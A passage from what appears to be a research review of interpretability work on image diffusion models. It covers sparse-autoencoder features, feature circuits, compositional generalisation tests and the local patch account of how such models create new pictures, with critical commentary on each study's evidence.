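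In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) searched for inputs that push a single channel of a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to high values. For one channel, the resulting images mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. Sparse features from the same layer gave cleaner images, such as a human figure. The examples are hand-picked and judged by eye, so they don't show how common such mixing is. A channel that responds to parts of many animals might encode one broad concept, "animal", instead of several narrow ones.

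A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo the overlap. The researcher trains it on the activations of a finished generator, whose own weights stay fixed. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of numbers at one position of a layer, the encoder computes a strength for every feature, and the decoder rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ from the strongest few:

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}))\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}.$$

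ReLU sets negative numbers to 0, TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the rest to 0, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned offset. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $\mathbf{f}_i$, is the direction of feature $i$. Training mainly minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2$.

Imagine a layer with two units, where "dog" has the direction $(1, 0)$, "grass" $(0, 1)$ and "ball" $(0.6, 0.8)$. A ball of strength 2 gives the activations $(1.2, 1.6)$. The first unit is positive for dogs and balls, and the second for grass and balls. Suppose the autoencoder has learned these three directions, uses them in both its encoder and decoder, and has $k = 1$ and $\mathbf{b} = 0$. The encoder computes 1.2 for dog, 1.6 for grass and $0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times 1.6 = 2$ for ball. TopK keeps only the largest value, which is ball, and the decoder returns the original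 activations, $2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$.

The method is less accurate when concepts share a position. A dog of strength 1 and a ball of strength 2 give $(2.2, 1.6)$, for which the encoder computes 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6. Again only the ball feature is left, now at 2.6, so the dog is missing from the code. A larger $k$ reduces such losses but makes more features active at each position.

### Naming features and predicting the layout

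Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 200,000 prompts. They chose the denoiser's middle block, which has an 8×8 grid of positions, and a nearby block on each side, with a 16×16 grid. They recorded what each block added to the activations at the start, middle and end of a 50-step generation. Each position has 1,280 numbers, and each autoencoder has 5,120 features, of which at most 10 or 20 are active at a position.

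At every step, the denoiser runs once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The sampler exaggerates the difference between the two predictions so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the two runs. The table gives the share of the variance in the activations that 20 active features explain:

| With prompt / empty prompt | First step | Middle | Last step |
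|---|---|---|---|
| Block before the middle | 60.5% / 66.9% | 45.1% / 44.5% | 44.8% / 44.6% |
| Middle block | 63.3% / 72.6% | 57.0% / 57.0% | 57.3% / 57.6% |
| Block after the middle | 65.3% / 77.7% | 52.9% / 53.3% | 52.5% / 52.5% |

The features computed with the prompt miss a third or more of the variance, so they describe the layer incompletely. The two runs differ clearly only at the first step, probably because the input is then pure noise and only the prompt specifies what to draw. By the middle of generation, the partly denoised picture contains much of the prompt's content, and both runs receive it.

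Training doesn't name the directions it produces, so the researchers generated pictures from another 40,000 prompts to name them. One network listed the objects in each finished picture, a second located them, and a third, SAM, outlined them. When a feature's map and an object's outline had an IoU above 0.5, the researchers added the object's name to the feature's list. One feature's list contains only "tree", while another's includes "field", "lawn" and "golf course".

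This cut-off is much higher than the 0.04 or 0.05 used in dissection, but the scores aren't comparable. Dissection measures overlap across all pictures together, whereas this procedure appears to compare a map and an outline one picture at a time. A feature could therefore be named after an object because of a few good matches, even if it is also active in many places where the object is absent.

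Tinaz and colleagues predict the layout by converting the names of the strongest features at each position into a word embedding. They compare this with the embedding of a noun in the prompt, such as "church", and predict that the church will appear at the positions where the two are similar enough.

The middle block's features at the first step predicted objects' regions with a mean IoU of about 0.26 over 5,000 new prompts. The denoiser computes these features before it first changes the noise. In the published example, the model's estimate of the finished picture shows no recognisable content at that stage. Comparing the features with this estimate is fairer than comparing them with the noisy picture, as Chen and colleagues did, but it is still only a visual check.

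An IoU of 0.26 is hard to interpret without a baseline. If an object fills a quarter of the picture, marking every pixel would score 0.25. The run with the empty prompt provides a partial baseline, because at the first step it receives only noise and can't contain information about whether the prompt mentions a dog. Tinaz and colleagues could still extract a coarse layout from this run, though it was less accurate. Some of the prediction may therefore come from common arrangements, or from noise patterns that favour a certain position for the main object, whatever it is. The higher accuracy of the run with the prompt is better evidence of object-specific information than the score of 0.26 itself.

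Accuracy rose until about the middle of generation and then levelled off, partly because the reference outlines contain errors. All three blocks predicted the layout. The block after the middle was the most accurate, and the middle block, with its coarser grid, was the least accurate. The features also became more specific over time. In one example, the region predicted for "church" at the last step left out the doors and windows, which suggests that separate features represent them by then.

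### Confining an object to one quadrant

To test whether the named features control the layout, Tinaz and colleagues tried to make an object appear only in a chosen quarter of the picture. Let $S$ be the positions in that quarter and $\Delta_p$ what the middle block adds to the activations at position $p$. Adding up the directions of all the features with the object's name on their lists gives a single direction $\mathbf{g}$ for the object. The published rule then amounts to

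$$\Delta'_p = \Delta_p + \beta\,\mathbf{g} \ \text{ for } p \in S, \qquad \Delta'_p = \Delta_p - \mathbf{g} \ \text{ for } p \notin S.$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the intervention, which the researchers scale by the size of the feature code at each position. They describe the rule as setting the features to $\beta$ inside the quadrant and to zero outside, but the equation doesn't do exactly that. If a dog feature has strength 3 at a position outside the quadrant, subtracting $\mathbf{g}$ leaves it at 2, and if the feature was absent there, it becomes −1. The intervention therefore strongly inserts the features in one quadrant and approximately removes them elsewhere.

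The main test used all four quadrants and ten objects, including a bee, a book, a car and a door. CLIPSeg, a network that scores how well each pixel matches a word, located the object in each picture. An edit succeeded if the centre of these scores was in the chosen quadrant. At the first step's setting, 80 percent of edits succeeded, compared with 25 percent for a random guess.

This result is more specific than moving the foreground, because the features are named after particular objects. In a published example, a flower that the experimenters didn't try to move also stayed in the picture. However, the scoring is lenient, because an object in the middle needs to shift only slightly for its centre to fall in the right quadrant, and a centre can be calculated from the scores even if the object is malformed. Adding equally strong features of a different object in the same quadrant would be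 a useful control.

The edit also needed a very large $\beta$ of 4,000. Tinaz and colleagues suggest this is because much of the information bypasses the edit, through connections that skip the middle block and through the run with the empty prompt.

### When layout and style become fixed

The researchers repeated the quadrant test later in generation. They also tried to change a picture's style by adding one feature at every position. They tested three features, for cartoons, paintings, and scenes of sea and sand, with 1,000 prompts. A style edit counted as a success if it increased the picture's similarity to the feature's names, as measured by the CLIP network. They used LPIPS to measure how much the edit changed the picture as a whole.

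| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the chosen quadrant | 80% | 35% | 23% |
| Picture closer to the target style | 69% | 93% | 78% |
| LPIPS after the style edit | 0.653 | 0.385 | 0.114 |

Early style edits rearranged the scene without giving it a consistent style. Middle edits changed the style while objects stayed in place, and late edits changed only minor textures. The 78 percent success rate for late edits overstates their effect, because any rise in the CLIP score counts as a success and the average rise was only 0.006, compared with 0.021 for middle edits.

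In one failed quadrant edit, adding book features to the top left midway through generation turned a teacup there into a book, but the large book that filled most of the picture stayed where it was. Apparently, the features could still change what was drawn at a place after the scene's layout had settled.

The comparison between times is not perfectly controlled. The intervention strength in the quadrant test was 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 late, and each time had its own autoencoder. The researchers matched style features across times by the similarity of their names, so an early failure could also be due to a poor match. But Chen and colleagues, using probes instead of sparse features, also found that late interventions couldn't move an object, which makes the layout result more convincing.

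Separate autoencoders make it hard to follow one feature through time. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, trained a single autoencoder on six moments of each generation in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The activations at one moment are largely predictable from those at the moment before, so the researchers subtracted the predictable part:

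$$\mathbf{r}_i = \mathbf{a}_i - (W_i\,\mathbf{a}_{i-1} + \mathbf{b}_i).$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the activations at moment $i$, and the autoencoder receives $\mathbf{a}_0$ and the remainders $\mathbf{r}_1$ to $\mathbf{r}_5$. If grass enters the activations at the second moment and stays there predictably, only $\mathbf{r}_1$ has to represent it. One learned feature behaves this way, appearing at the second transition and then persisting over a grassy area.

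With this method, 64 percent of the features acted mainly at one transition, meaning that at least three fifths of their measured change occurred there. Without the subtraction, 4 percent did. Part of this gap comes from measuring change relative to the same predictions. When change was measured as simple differences between moments, the shares were 59 percent with the subtraction and 37 percent without it.

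A separate test used 290 pairs of prompts, such as one for a cat and one for a tiger, and switched the model from the first prompt to the second at one of four known times. The five features that changed most identified the time of the switch in 60 percent of cases, where chance is 25 percent. They didn't identify the kind of edit, and Yeung and colleagues don't determine what the features mean or what causal role they play. The study therefore supports the claim that scene content enters at particular times, but it provides less evidence about whether that content is divided into objects.

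### Turning features on and off in SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo can draw a picture in a single denoising step, so the order in which it settles layout and style can't be an order of steps. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on four of the blocks through which the prompt enters the model, using 1.5 million prompts. They found that the blocks have different roles:

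- The block before the middle affects composition, including the size and position of objects.
- The middle block has subtle effects that are hard to describe.
- The first block after the middle adds local details, such as buttons on a suit.
- The next block adds colour, texture and style.

This order resembles the one over time in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but here it runs through the layers, as in the scene GANs. Users of the model already knew some of these roles, and the sparse features show them in more detail.

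In a picture of a sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, weakening one composition feature removed strings of lights, and weakening another removed umbrellas and tents. Strengthening the same features enhanced these objects or changed their form. To weaken a feature, the researchers subtracted six times its current contribution, which pushes it well past zero. This is a stronger change than ablating the feature, and it could have effects that ablation would not.

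For a systematic test, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of pictures from the same noise and nearly identical prompts, such as one for a bunny and one for a pig. A segmentation model outlined the animal in each picture. The researchers ranked features by how much stronger each was inside the pig's outline than inside the bunny's. They then generated the bunny again, subtracting its most characteristic features and adding the pig's. They compared this with transferring single neurons, and with steering, which transfers the difference in raw activations.

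The comparison covered nine types of edit, with 20 to 47 examples each. In eight of the nine types, sparse features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than individual neurons or steering did for the same amount of change. The advantage over neurons supports the superposition hypothesis, since mixtures of neurons gave better control than individual neurons. Steering was also highly effective, so an object edit doesn't always need a sparse autoencoder.

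The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was that the object moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. In a GAN, nothing prompts the generator to add a tree back after an ablation removes it. But SDXL Turbo still receives a prompt naming the object through 11 blocks, and the intervention covers only four of them. The other seven may well add the object back wherever the edit hasn't suppressed it.

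### Tracing features from the prompt to the picture

Finding out how an object feature in the image depends on the words of the prompt requires tracing it back through several layers. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) does this for FLUX.1[schnell], a multimodal diffusion transformer that generates an image in four steps. In the model's first 19 blocks, image patches and prompt tokens pass through separate streams that exchange information only through attention. Between the attention operations, each stream has small networks called MLPs that process one position at a time.

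A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point, but an MLP transforms them nonlinearly before the next point. Mazur and colleagues therefore trained transcoders, which take an MLP's input and predict its output as a sum of a few features. For one picture, they also held fixed the attention pattern and the scaling of the activations. The input $h_*$ that determines whether a later feature activates then becomes a simple sum:

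$$h_* = b_* + \sum_i z_i\,w_{i \to *} + \text{other terms}.$$

Each earlier feature contributes its strength $z_i$ times a weight $w_{i \to *}$, and the other terms cover the original inputs and the transcoders' errors. As an invented example, suppose a feature on the words "stop sign" has strength 3 and weight 0.4 towards redness, and a feature on "white" has strength 2 and weight −0.5. Together they contribute 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, so the sign would lean towards red although the prompt asks for white. Drawing these contributions layer by layer gives a graph of features, called a feature circuit.

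The graphs are only partial explanations. For features in the image stream, earlier features accounted for 46 percent of the sum and errors for 30 percent. The graphs also don't explain why attention selects some of the information it can carry. The examples come from an exploratory search through roughly 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so the tests on new prompts are more important than the graphs.

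In ten such tests, annotators compared pictures made with and without an intervention, but did not know which intervention it was. Five tests had three annotators each, and the other five had one. The interventions multiplied a feature's strength by a number such as −30, which reverses the feature and makes it much stronger. Like the edits in SDXL Turbo, they change the feature far more than ablation does.

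Suppressing the prompt's cat features in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 percent of pictures, while suppressing them with the same strength in the last two steps removed it from none of 36. Keeping the strength the same avoids one weakness of the quadrant comparison. The result is consistent with the graphs, in which the text stream's share of the contributions fell from 89.9 percent at the first step to 5.4 percent at the fourth.

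Replacing an object was harder than removing it. Suppressing dog features removed the dog in 29 of 36 pictures but produced a cat in only one. Mazur and colleagues found another feature, active on the word "dog", that seemed to suppress cat features. Reversing it together with the dog features turned the dog into a cat in 36.1 percent of pictures, although this test also suppressed the dog features less strongly.

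Two text features, for "left" and "right", controlled position. When the prompt placed a red object on the left, weakening "left" and strengthening "right" put the object in the right half of 85 percent of pictures. At three times that strength, most pictures were unrecognisable. The researchers found no clear position features in the image stream, so the test shows how the prompt specifies position but not how the image stream encodes it.

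In a test on 85 pictures of reflections in water, suppressing a reflection feature in layer 11 removed or weakened the reflection in 44 pictures, and the water stayed intact in 38 of those. As a control, two other features from that layer were suppressed at the same strength, which changed none of the pictures. However, the graph had ranked these two far below the main feature, and they may have been only weakly active, so multiplying their activations might have had little effect anyway.

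The colour test gives the clearest measurement of selectivity. FLUX often draws a red object when the prompt asks for an unusual colour, such as a white stop sign. With 8 prompts and 30 random seeds each, the researchers suppressed a feature for redness in the image stream, alone or together with three text features that they selected in different ways:

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
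|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Redness only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Plus three by contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Plus three that are often active with redness | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

In most pictures, the features from the graph changed the colour and left a recognisable object. The 13.8 percent failure rate amounts to about 33 of 240 pictures, and 30 of those came from a single prompt, for a blue strawberry on a white plate. The object was lost in only about three of the 210 pictures from the other seven prompts. Mazur and colleagues suggest that colour is part of what makes some objects recognisable, so changing the colour can sometimes mean losing the object.

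The evidence that the graph selects better features is weaker. Its features scored 82.1 percent, against 76.7 percent for features that are often active with redness, but the difference is not statistically significant. One annotator provided all the labels, and when a vision-language model labelled the same pictures, the difference in destroyed objects shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 points. On two related models, again with labels from a vision-language model, the graph's features did better on both measures. Among cases where the unedited model drew the wrong colour, they still destroyed 33.3 percent of objects in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with 7.2 percent in FLUX.1[dev].

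### Plausible features in untrained networks

Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that a sparse autoencoder can find plausible features even in a language model that has never been trained. If the same is true of image generators, a list of features with sensible names is weak evidence that the generator learned to divide scenes into objects.

There are reasons to expect the problem with images, at least late in generation, when the denoiser's input is a nearly finished picture. A network with random weights would still respond differently to blue sky and green grass, and an autoencoder could turn those differences into features whose maps match sky and grass. Tinaz and colleagues also found features that activate only in a particular corner or along an edge of the picture, whatever it shows. They suggest that the autoencoder uses such features to reduce its error when it can't find enough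 meaningful ones.

Tinaz and colleagues report no control with an untrained network. The comparisons above from Surkov and colleagues and Mazur and colleagues use other neurons, directions or features within a trained generator, so they can't serve as that control. The nearest control for a diffusion model comes from Chen and colleagues, whose probes found the foreground much less accurately in an untrained denoiser than in the trained one. However, those probes were trained on labelled masks, while an autoencoder learns its features without them.

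A direct control would be to run an untrained copy of the denoiser on the same noisy pictures and prompts, train an autoencoder on its activations, and name the features in the same way. If many of those features could be named, the late feature maps in particular would be weaker evidence. The first-step layout predictions should be harder to reproduce with an untrained copy, because random weights have no obvious way to predict from noise and a prompt where a dog will appear.

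The objection applies less to the successful edits, since moving a bee or removing a cat requires directions that the trained generator responds to in the right way. But these edits don't show that the autoencoder's list of features matches how the generator divides a scene. Steering with raw activation differences, which uses no such list, also changed objects in SDXL Turbo.

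## Tests on scenes with known parts and the local patch account

Mazur and colleagues could count how often FLUX drew a white stop sign on request, but not how many white stop signs were in its training pictures. Photographs also have no agreed list of true parts, since a church could count as one object or as walls, doors and a tower. Researchers can avoid both problems by making the training pictures themselves. They choose factors such as shape and colour, and leave out some combinations. If the generator then draws one of the missing combinations when asked, it can't be copying a stored picture.

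### Small blue triangles

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, used 28×28-pixel pictures of one object on a blank background. The object is a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which gives eight classes. They trained a diffusion model on the large red circle and the three classes that differ from it in one property, and withheld the other four. Three of the withheld classes differ from the nearest training class in one property, and the fourth, the small blue triangle, differs in two.

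The model received shape, colour and size as separate conditioning labels with every picture, so it didn't have to discover that these properties are separate. It still had to learn to draw new combinations of them.

The researchers scored 50 generated pictures per class with linear classifiers they had trained to identify shape, colour and size. A picture counted as correct only if all three properties were correct. Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the fourth pass through the training data, when nearly everything was still red. Blue objects that differed from a training class in only one property appeared around the 20th pass, and small blue triangles around the 40th. Okawa and colleagues describe the final result as perfect compositional generalisation.

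The late success looks sudden partly because of the scoring. If the model has a chance $p$ of learning each of $n$ abilities at every training step, independently of the others, the probability that it has learned all of them after $t$ steps is

$$P(n) = \big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n .$$

If a model has a 50 percent chance of having each of three abilities, it has only a 12.5 percent chance of having all three. At 80 percent for each ability, the chance of having all three is 51 percent, and at 95 percent it is 86 percent. Steady progress on each ability can therefore look like a jump, without any sudden reorganisation inside the network.

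Success also depended on which classes were in the training set. If the only small objects in training were blue triangles, the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on the missing classes didn't fix this. One mirrored version of the successful training set failed in the same way, so separate labels evidently don't guarantee that a model can control each attribute separately.

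A test on 15,000 celebrity faces, labelled for gender, smiling and hair colour, partly reproduced the order of learning. However, the classifiers in both tests examined only finished pictures, and Okawa and colleagues did not measure or change the model's activations. Their results therefore show that the model recombines these properties in its output, but not how the network encodes them.

### Two coordinates and the geometry of their code

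Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose*, examined the activations. Their 32×32-pixel greyscale images show either a blurred spot or a cross made of a vertical and a horizontal stripe. The only factors are the horizontal position $x$ and the vertical position $y$, which the diffusion model received as conditioning inputs.

In the main test, the researchers withheld every cross with $x$ or $y$ between 13 and 19. When asked for a cross with a withheld $x$ and a familiar $y$, the model usually got $y$ right and $x$ wrong. It could therefore control one coordinate without the other, but it couldn't fill a gap in the values of a single coordinate.

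The researchers then added pictures of single stripes at every position, including the withheld ones. The model then drew crosses accurately throughout the withheld region, although no training picture showed a cross there. A model trained only on single stripes tended to draw one stripe instead of two, so the training set also needed some examples of two stripes combined. With spots in place of crosses, accuracy in the withheld region reached 70 percent, and was similar when the training set included only 20 percent of the spots.

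To study the internal code, Liang and colleagues joined opposite edges of the picture, so that each coordinate runs around a circle. A network could encode two circular coordinates as angles $\theta_x$ and $\theta_y$ in at least two ways:

$$\text{separate: } (\cos\theta_x,\ \sin\theta_x,\ \cos\theta_y,\ \sin\theta_y),$$
$$\text{coupled: } \big((R+r\cos\theta_y)\cos\theta_x,\ (R+r\cos\theta_y)\sin\theta_x,\ r\sin\theta_y\big).$$

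Changing $y$ doesn't affect the first two numbers in the separate code, but it changes all three numbers in the coupled code, which is the surface of an ordinary doughnut. The two surfaces have the same topology, so telling them apart requires measuring dimension and angle.

A code mainly occupies about $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ dimensions, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, so four equal variances give 4. At one layer of the trained network, this number settled at about 7, with four directions clearly the strongest. The directions for $x$ were mostly at right angles to those for $y$, as in the separate code. But the directions for different values of $x$ were also nearly at right angles to each other, as if the values were unrelated categories. This probably explains why the model couldn't fill gaps.

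This is the closest match in a synthetic test to a compositional representation, but the condition already consisted of two separate numbers, so the network may have preserved that division instead of finding it. Liang and colleagues also didn't intervene on the activations, for example by replacing the code for $x$ to see whether the spot moved only sideways. In a preliminary version of the work, *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, Liang, Liu and Fiete (2024) found that the model still learned the two coordinates together when one varied more often than the other in training. They took this as a possible sign that the model had not fully separated them.

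*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) also finds that adding stripes helps the network draw spots in withheld regions. It attributes the improvement to the network learning to add horizontal and vertical patterns as pixels. If so, the network may not need an abstract code for position to succeed with withheld positions.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) withheld a less visual kind of combination, pairs of numbers to be added. The letters A to W stand for the numbers 0 to 22, and sums wrap around at 23, so D (3) plus V (21) gives B (1). A small diffusion transformer, conditioned on pictures of two letters, draws the letter for their sum. It trained on 90 percent of the pairs and became almost perfect on the rest long after memorising the training pairs.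 Its activations represented the two numbers as waves, which a later layer combined into the products that appear in the formulas for $\cos(a+b)$ and $\sin(a+b)$.

Kim and colleagues also added noise to a picture of a wrong answer and let the model continue denoising from there. The model could correct the answer only if enough noise remained, and a measure of how concentrated the waves were in its activations predicted this cut-off well ($R^2 = 0.84$). This shows that a diffusion model can learn a rule that applies to new pairs, but the rule concerns arithmetic rather than parts of a scene.

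### New pictures from local patches

In all these tests, labels or other pictures specified what to combine. Kamb and Ganguli explain how a diffusion model could produce new pictures without that information and without variables for objects.

A diffusion model learns to estimate the original picture behind a noisy one. With a finite training set, the best estimate is an average of all the training pictures, weighted by how likely each is to be the original. As the noise decreases, the most likely picture gets more of the weight, which pulls the noisy picture closer to it and makes it more likely still. Eventually one training picture has all the weight. A network that did its training task perfectly could therefore only reproduce pictures from its training set.

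Convolutional networks can't do the task perfectly because the change they make at each pixel depends only on a limited neighbourhood (locality) and they apply the same rule at every position (equivariance). Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible denoiser under these two limits. It does what the ideal denoiser does, but separately at each pixel and with patches instead of whole pictures.

Let $\phi$ be the noisy picture, $\phi(p)$ its value at pixel $p$, and $\phi_{\Omega_p}$ the square patch around $p$. Let $\varphi$ stand for any patch of the same size from anywhere in any training picture, with $\varphi(0)$ its central pixel. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is almost nothing else. The change that the denoiser computes for pixel $p$ is

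$$M_t[\phi](p) = \frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_{\varphi}\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\varphi(0)-\phi(p)\big)\,W_t(\varphi),$$

$$W_t(\varphi) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi_{\Omega_p}-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\varphi\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right),$$

where the weights $W_t$ add up to 1. Every training patch pulls the pixel towards its own central value, and patches that resemble the surroundings pull harder.

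Suppose there are only two training patches, one with a white centre and one with a black centre, at squared distances of 1 and 3 from the noisy patch. When the noise variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5, the white-centred patch has a weight of 0.88 and the black-centred patch 0.12. If the variance falls to 0.25 while the distances stay the same, the weights become 0.98 and 0.02. The centre pixel ends up white, but pixels far away may end up matching patches from other pictures.

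Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if the process settles, every pixel in the result equals the central pixel of the training patch that best matches that pixel's surroundings. Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. With 3×3-pixel patches, the denoiser can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch, so these two pictures yield an enormous number of new ones.

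### Predicting what trained networks draw

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. They first measured how large a neighbourhood the network used at each moment and set the formula's patch size to match. The neighbourhoods began large and shrank as the noise decreased. The table gives the median $r^2$ between the formula's pictures and the network's, where 1 is a perfect match.

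| | Digits (MNIST) | Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR10) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| U-Net | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures, including 0.95 for the best network on CIFAR10. For the U-Net on faces, the formula worked best when patches could come only from the same position in the training pictures. The U-Net can cover the whole picture, so it could learn where eyes and mouths belong.

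The formula also reproduced particular mistakes. Networks trained on clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs, and the formula produced the same extra leg from the same noise. Late in generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can become a leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere. A network with a separate variable for each leg would be less likely to make this mistake.

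Attention weakens the match because it lets every position use information from every other. For a U-Net with attention that others had trained on CIFAR10, the median $r^2$ fell to 0.77 over 100 pictures. The ideal denoiser, which only reproduces training pictures, scored 0.48. In the largest group of examples, the network seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic and smooth the background around it. So a prediction can have a fairly high pixel score and still lack the object that a person would notice first.

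### Where locality comes from

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the convolutional architecture. According to Bradley's *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025), Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues argue in *Locality in image diffusion models emerges from data statistics* (2025) that it comes instead from statistical properties of the training pictures. In most photographs, nearby pixels are the best guide to what a noisy pixel should be, so any good denoiser might rely mainly on them. If so, even a transformer with no built-in preference for nearby pixels could work partly with patches. Bradley's summary mentions no intervention inside a network. *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) also focuses on the data and examines which distributions allow local denoising.

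Bradley varied how local a network was and tested whether it could draw more objects than its training pictures contained. She used CLEVR, a dataset of computer-made scenes with simple objects, and supplied object locations as conditions. One model received a grid marking every object, another a grid marking one randomly chosen object, and a third a list of coordinates. For each model, the table gives the number of requested locations up to which it succeeded at least sometimes.

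| Objects per training picture | Grid, all objects | Grid, one object | List, all objects | Grid, one object, local network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1–3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 1–5 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

For the last column, Bradley changed the architecture so that each pixel depended only on nearby pixels and nearby conditions, then trained the network on the same data and labels as in the third column. The limit for training pictures with one to three objects rose from 2 to 9. A local version of the list model also reached 9. Making the architecture local was therefore enough to make a failing model generalise.

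Her theory explains why. Suppose condition $c_j$ controls only the pixels in a region $M_j$, and the regions don't overlap. The distribution of pictures $\mathbf{x}$ is then a product:

$$p(\mathbf{x}\mid c_1,\dots,c_K)=p(\mathbf{x}_{\text{rest}}\mid\varnothing)\prod_{j=1}^{K}p(\mathbf{x}_{M_j}\mid c_j),$$

where $\varnothing$ means no condition. Bradley proves that this holds exactly when the denoiser's output in each region depends only on that region's pixels and condition. In this special case, being local and having separate parts are the same thing. Objects in real scenes cast shadows and hide one another, so the product is at best an approximation for them.

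Her results for SDXL, a large text-to-image model, are less clear. The prompt asked for a dog, a horse and a cat side by side, from left to right. Replacing one word with padding affected different places in the picture almost equally, so the words didn't act locally. SDXL also rarely put all three animals in the right places.

Bradley then looked for separation in SDXL's activations, using 24 prompts for animals, art styles, foods and accessories. In her theory, concepts that combine independently should shift the activations in perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity of 0. The average similarity was 0.27 to 0.33 between categories and 0.41 to 0.47 within them, so the categories were somewhat separated but far from independent. The ratio of within-category to between-category similarity was 1.4 to 1.6, hardly better than the 1.42 she measured in the pixels. She calls these experiments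 suggestive, and she didn't alter the activations.

*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) also argues that ordinary diffusion models fail to extrapolate, and finds that combining separately trained models is less effective than using a single conditional model.

### Which findings a mosaic could reproduce

Kamb and Ganguli demonstrated their account on pictures of about 32×32 pixels, mostly of a single centred thing, and didn't intervene on any network's activations. Applying it to pictures of churches and kitchens is an inference, and an especially uncertain one for the Progressive GAN. That network's first layer mixes the whole latent vector into every unit, so distant parts of a picture can share information from the start, although later layers do combine neighbouring positions.

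With that caution, a mosaic could put doors only on buildings and replace removed trees with walls. Because its early patches are large, it would also settle the layout before the details, as Stable Diffusion does. So none of these findings is good evidence of object variables by itself.

Some of the synthetic results also fit the local patch account. A cross at a withheld position needs only stripes and a crossing, and the training pictures contain both at other positions. Small blue triangles fit less well, because the only blue objects in training were circles, so no patch had a blue corner. Very small patches might still produce a rough blue triangle. Okawa and colleagues got similar results without attention, but a convolutional network may be able to cover a whole picture of 28×28 pixels without it. A purely local denoiser could not do Kim and colleagues' sums, because the right letter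 depends on two other pictures.

The selective removal of trees is harder to explain. The formula contains training patches but no units, so it makes no prediction about setting 20 units to zero. The nearest equivalent would be to delete every patch that contains leaves, which should remove ivy and hedges along with the trees. But a trained network doesn't search a store of patches, and it might well compute something close to the formula using units that respond to trees. So the network could have internal variables for objects even if its output is a mosaic of patches.

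The movement of foreground objects in Stable Diffusion is the clearest case that the patch account does not explain. A single direction in the activations moved objects that have few patches in common. Chen and colleagues also made their changes in attention layers, which the theory leaves out.

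## What an intervention effect can and cannot show

If a picture changes after an experimenter alters something inside a generator, the alteration caused the change. To conclude that the generator has a separate variable for the object that changed, we also need to know how the researchers chose what to alter, what they compared the alteration with, and whether they examined the rest of the picture. The table compares eight of the experiments on these points.

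| Experiment | Alteration | Basis for choosing it | Measured effect | Control | Check on other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees in churches | 20 units set to zero | Highest IoU for trees | 53.3% fewer tree pixels | Random units, but only for artifacts | Examples |
| People and furniture in conference rooms | 20 units per class set to zero | Search for the largest causal effect | Share of the class's pixels removed | Random units, but only for artifacts | Examples |
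| Doors in churches | 20 units set high at one position | IoU for doors, or the same search | New door pixels | Same change at other positions | Examples |
| Parts of faces and animals | Groups of units exchanged between pictures | Clusters of influence maps | Transferred features, by eye | Ordinary generated pictures | FID of whole pictures |
| Domes into spires | Weights of one layer | Places marked by a user | 92.0% of dome pixels changed | Same layer, any direction | LPIPS outside the domes: 0.02 |
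| Foreground in Stable Diffusion | Activations in nine layers | Gradient of a probe | Overlap with the new place: 0.69 | Original picture: 0.46 | None |
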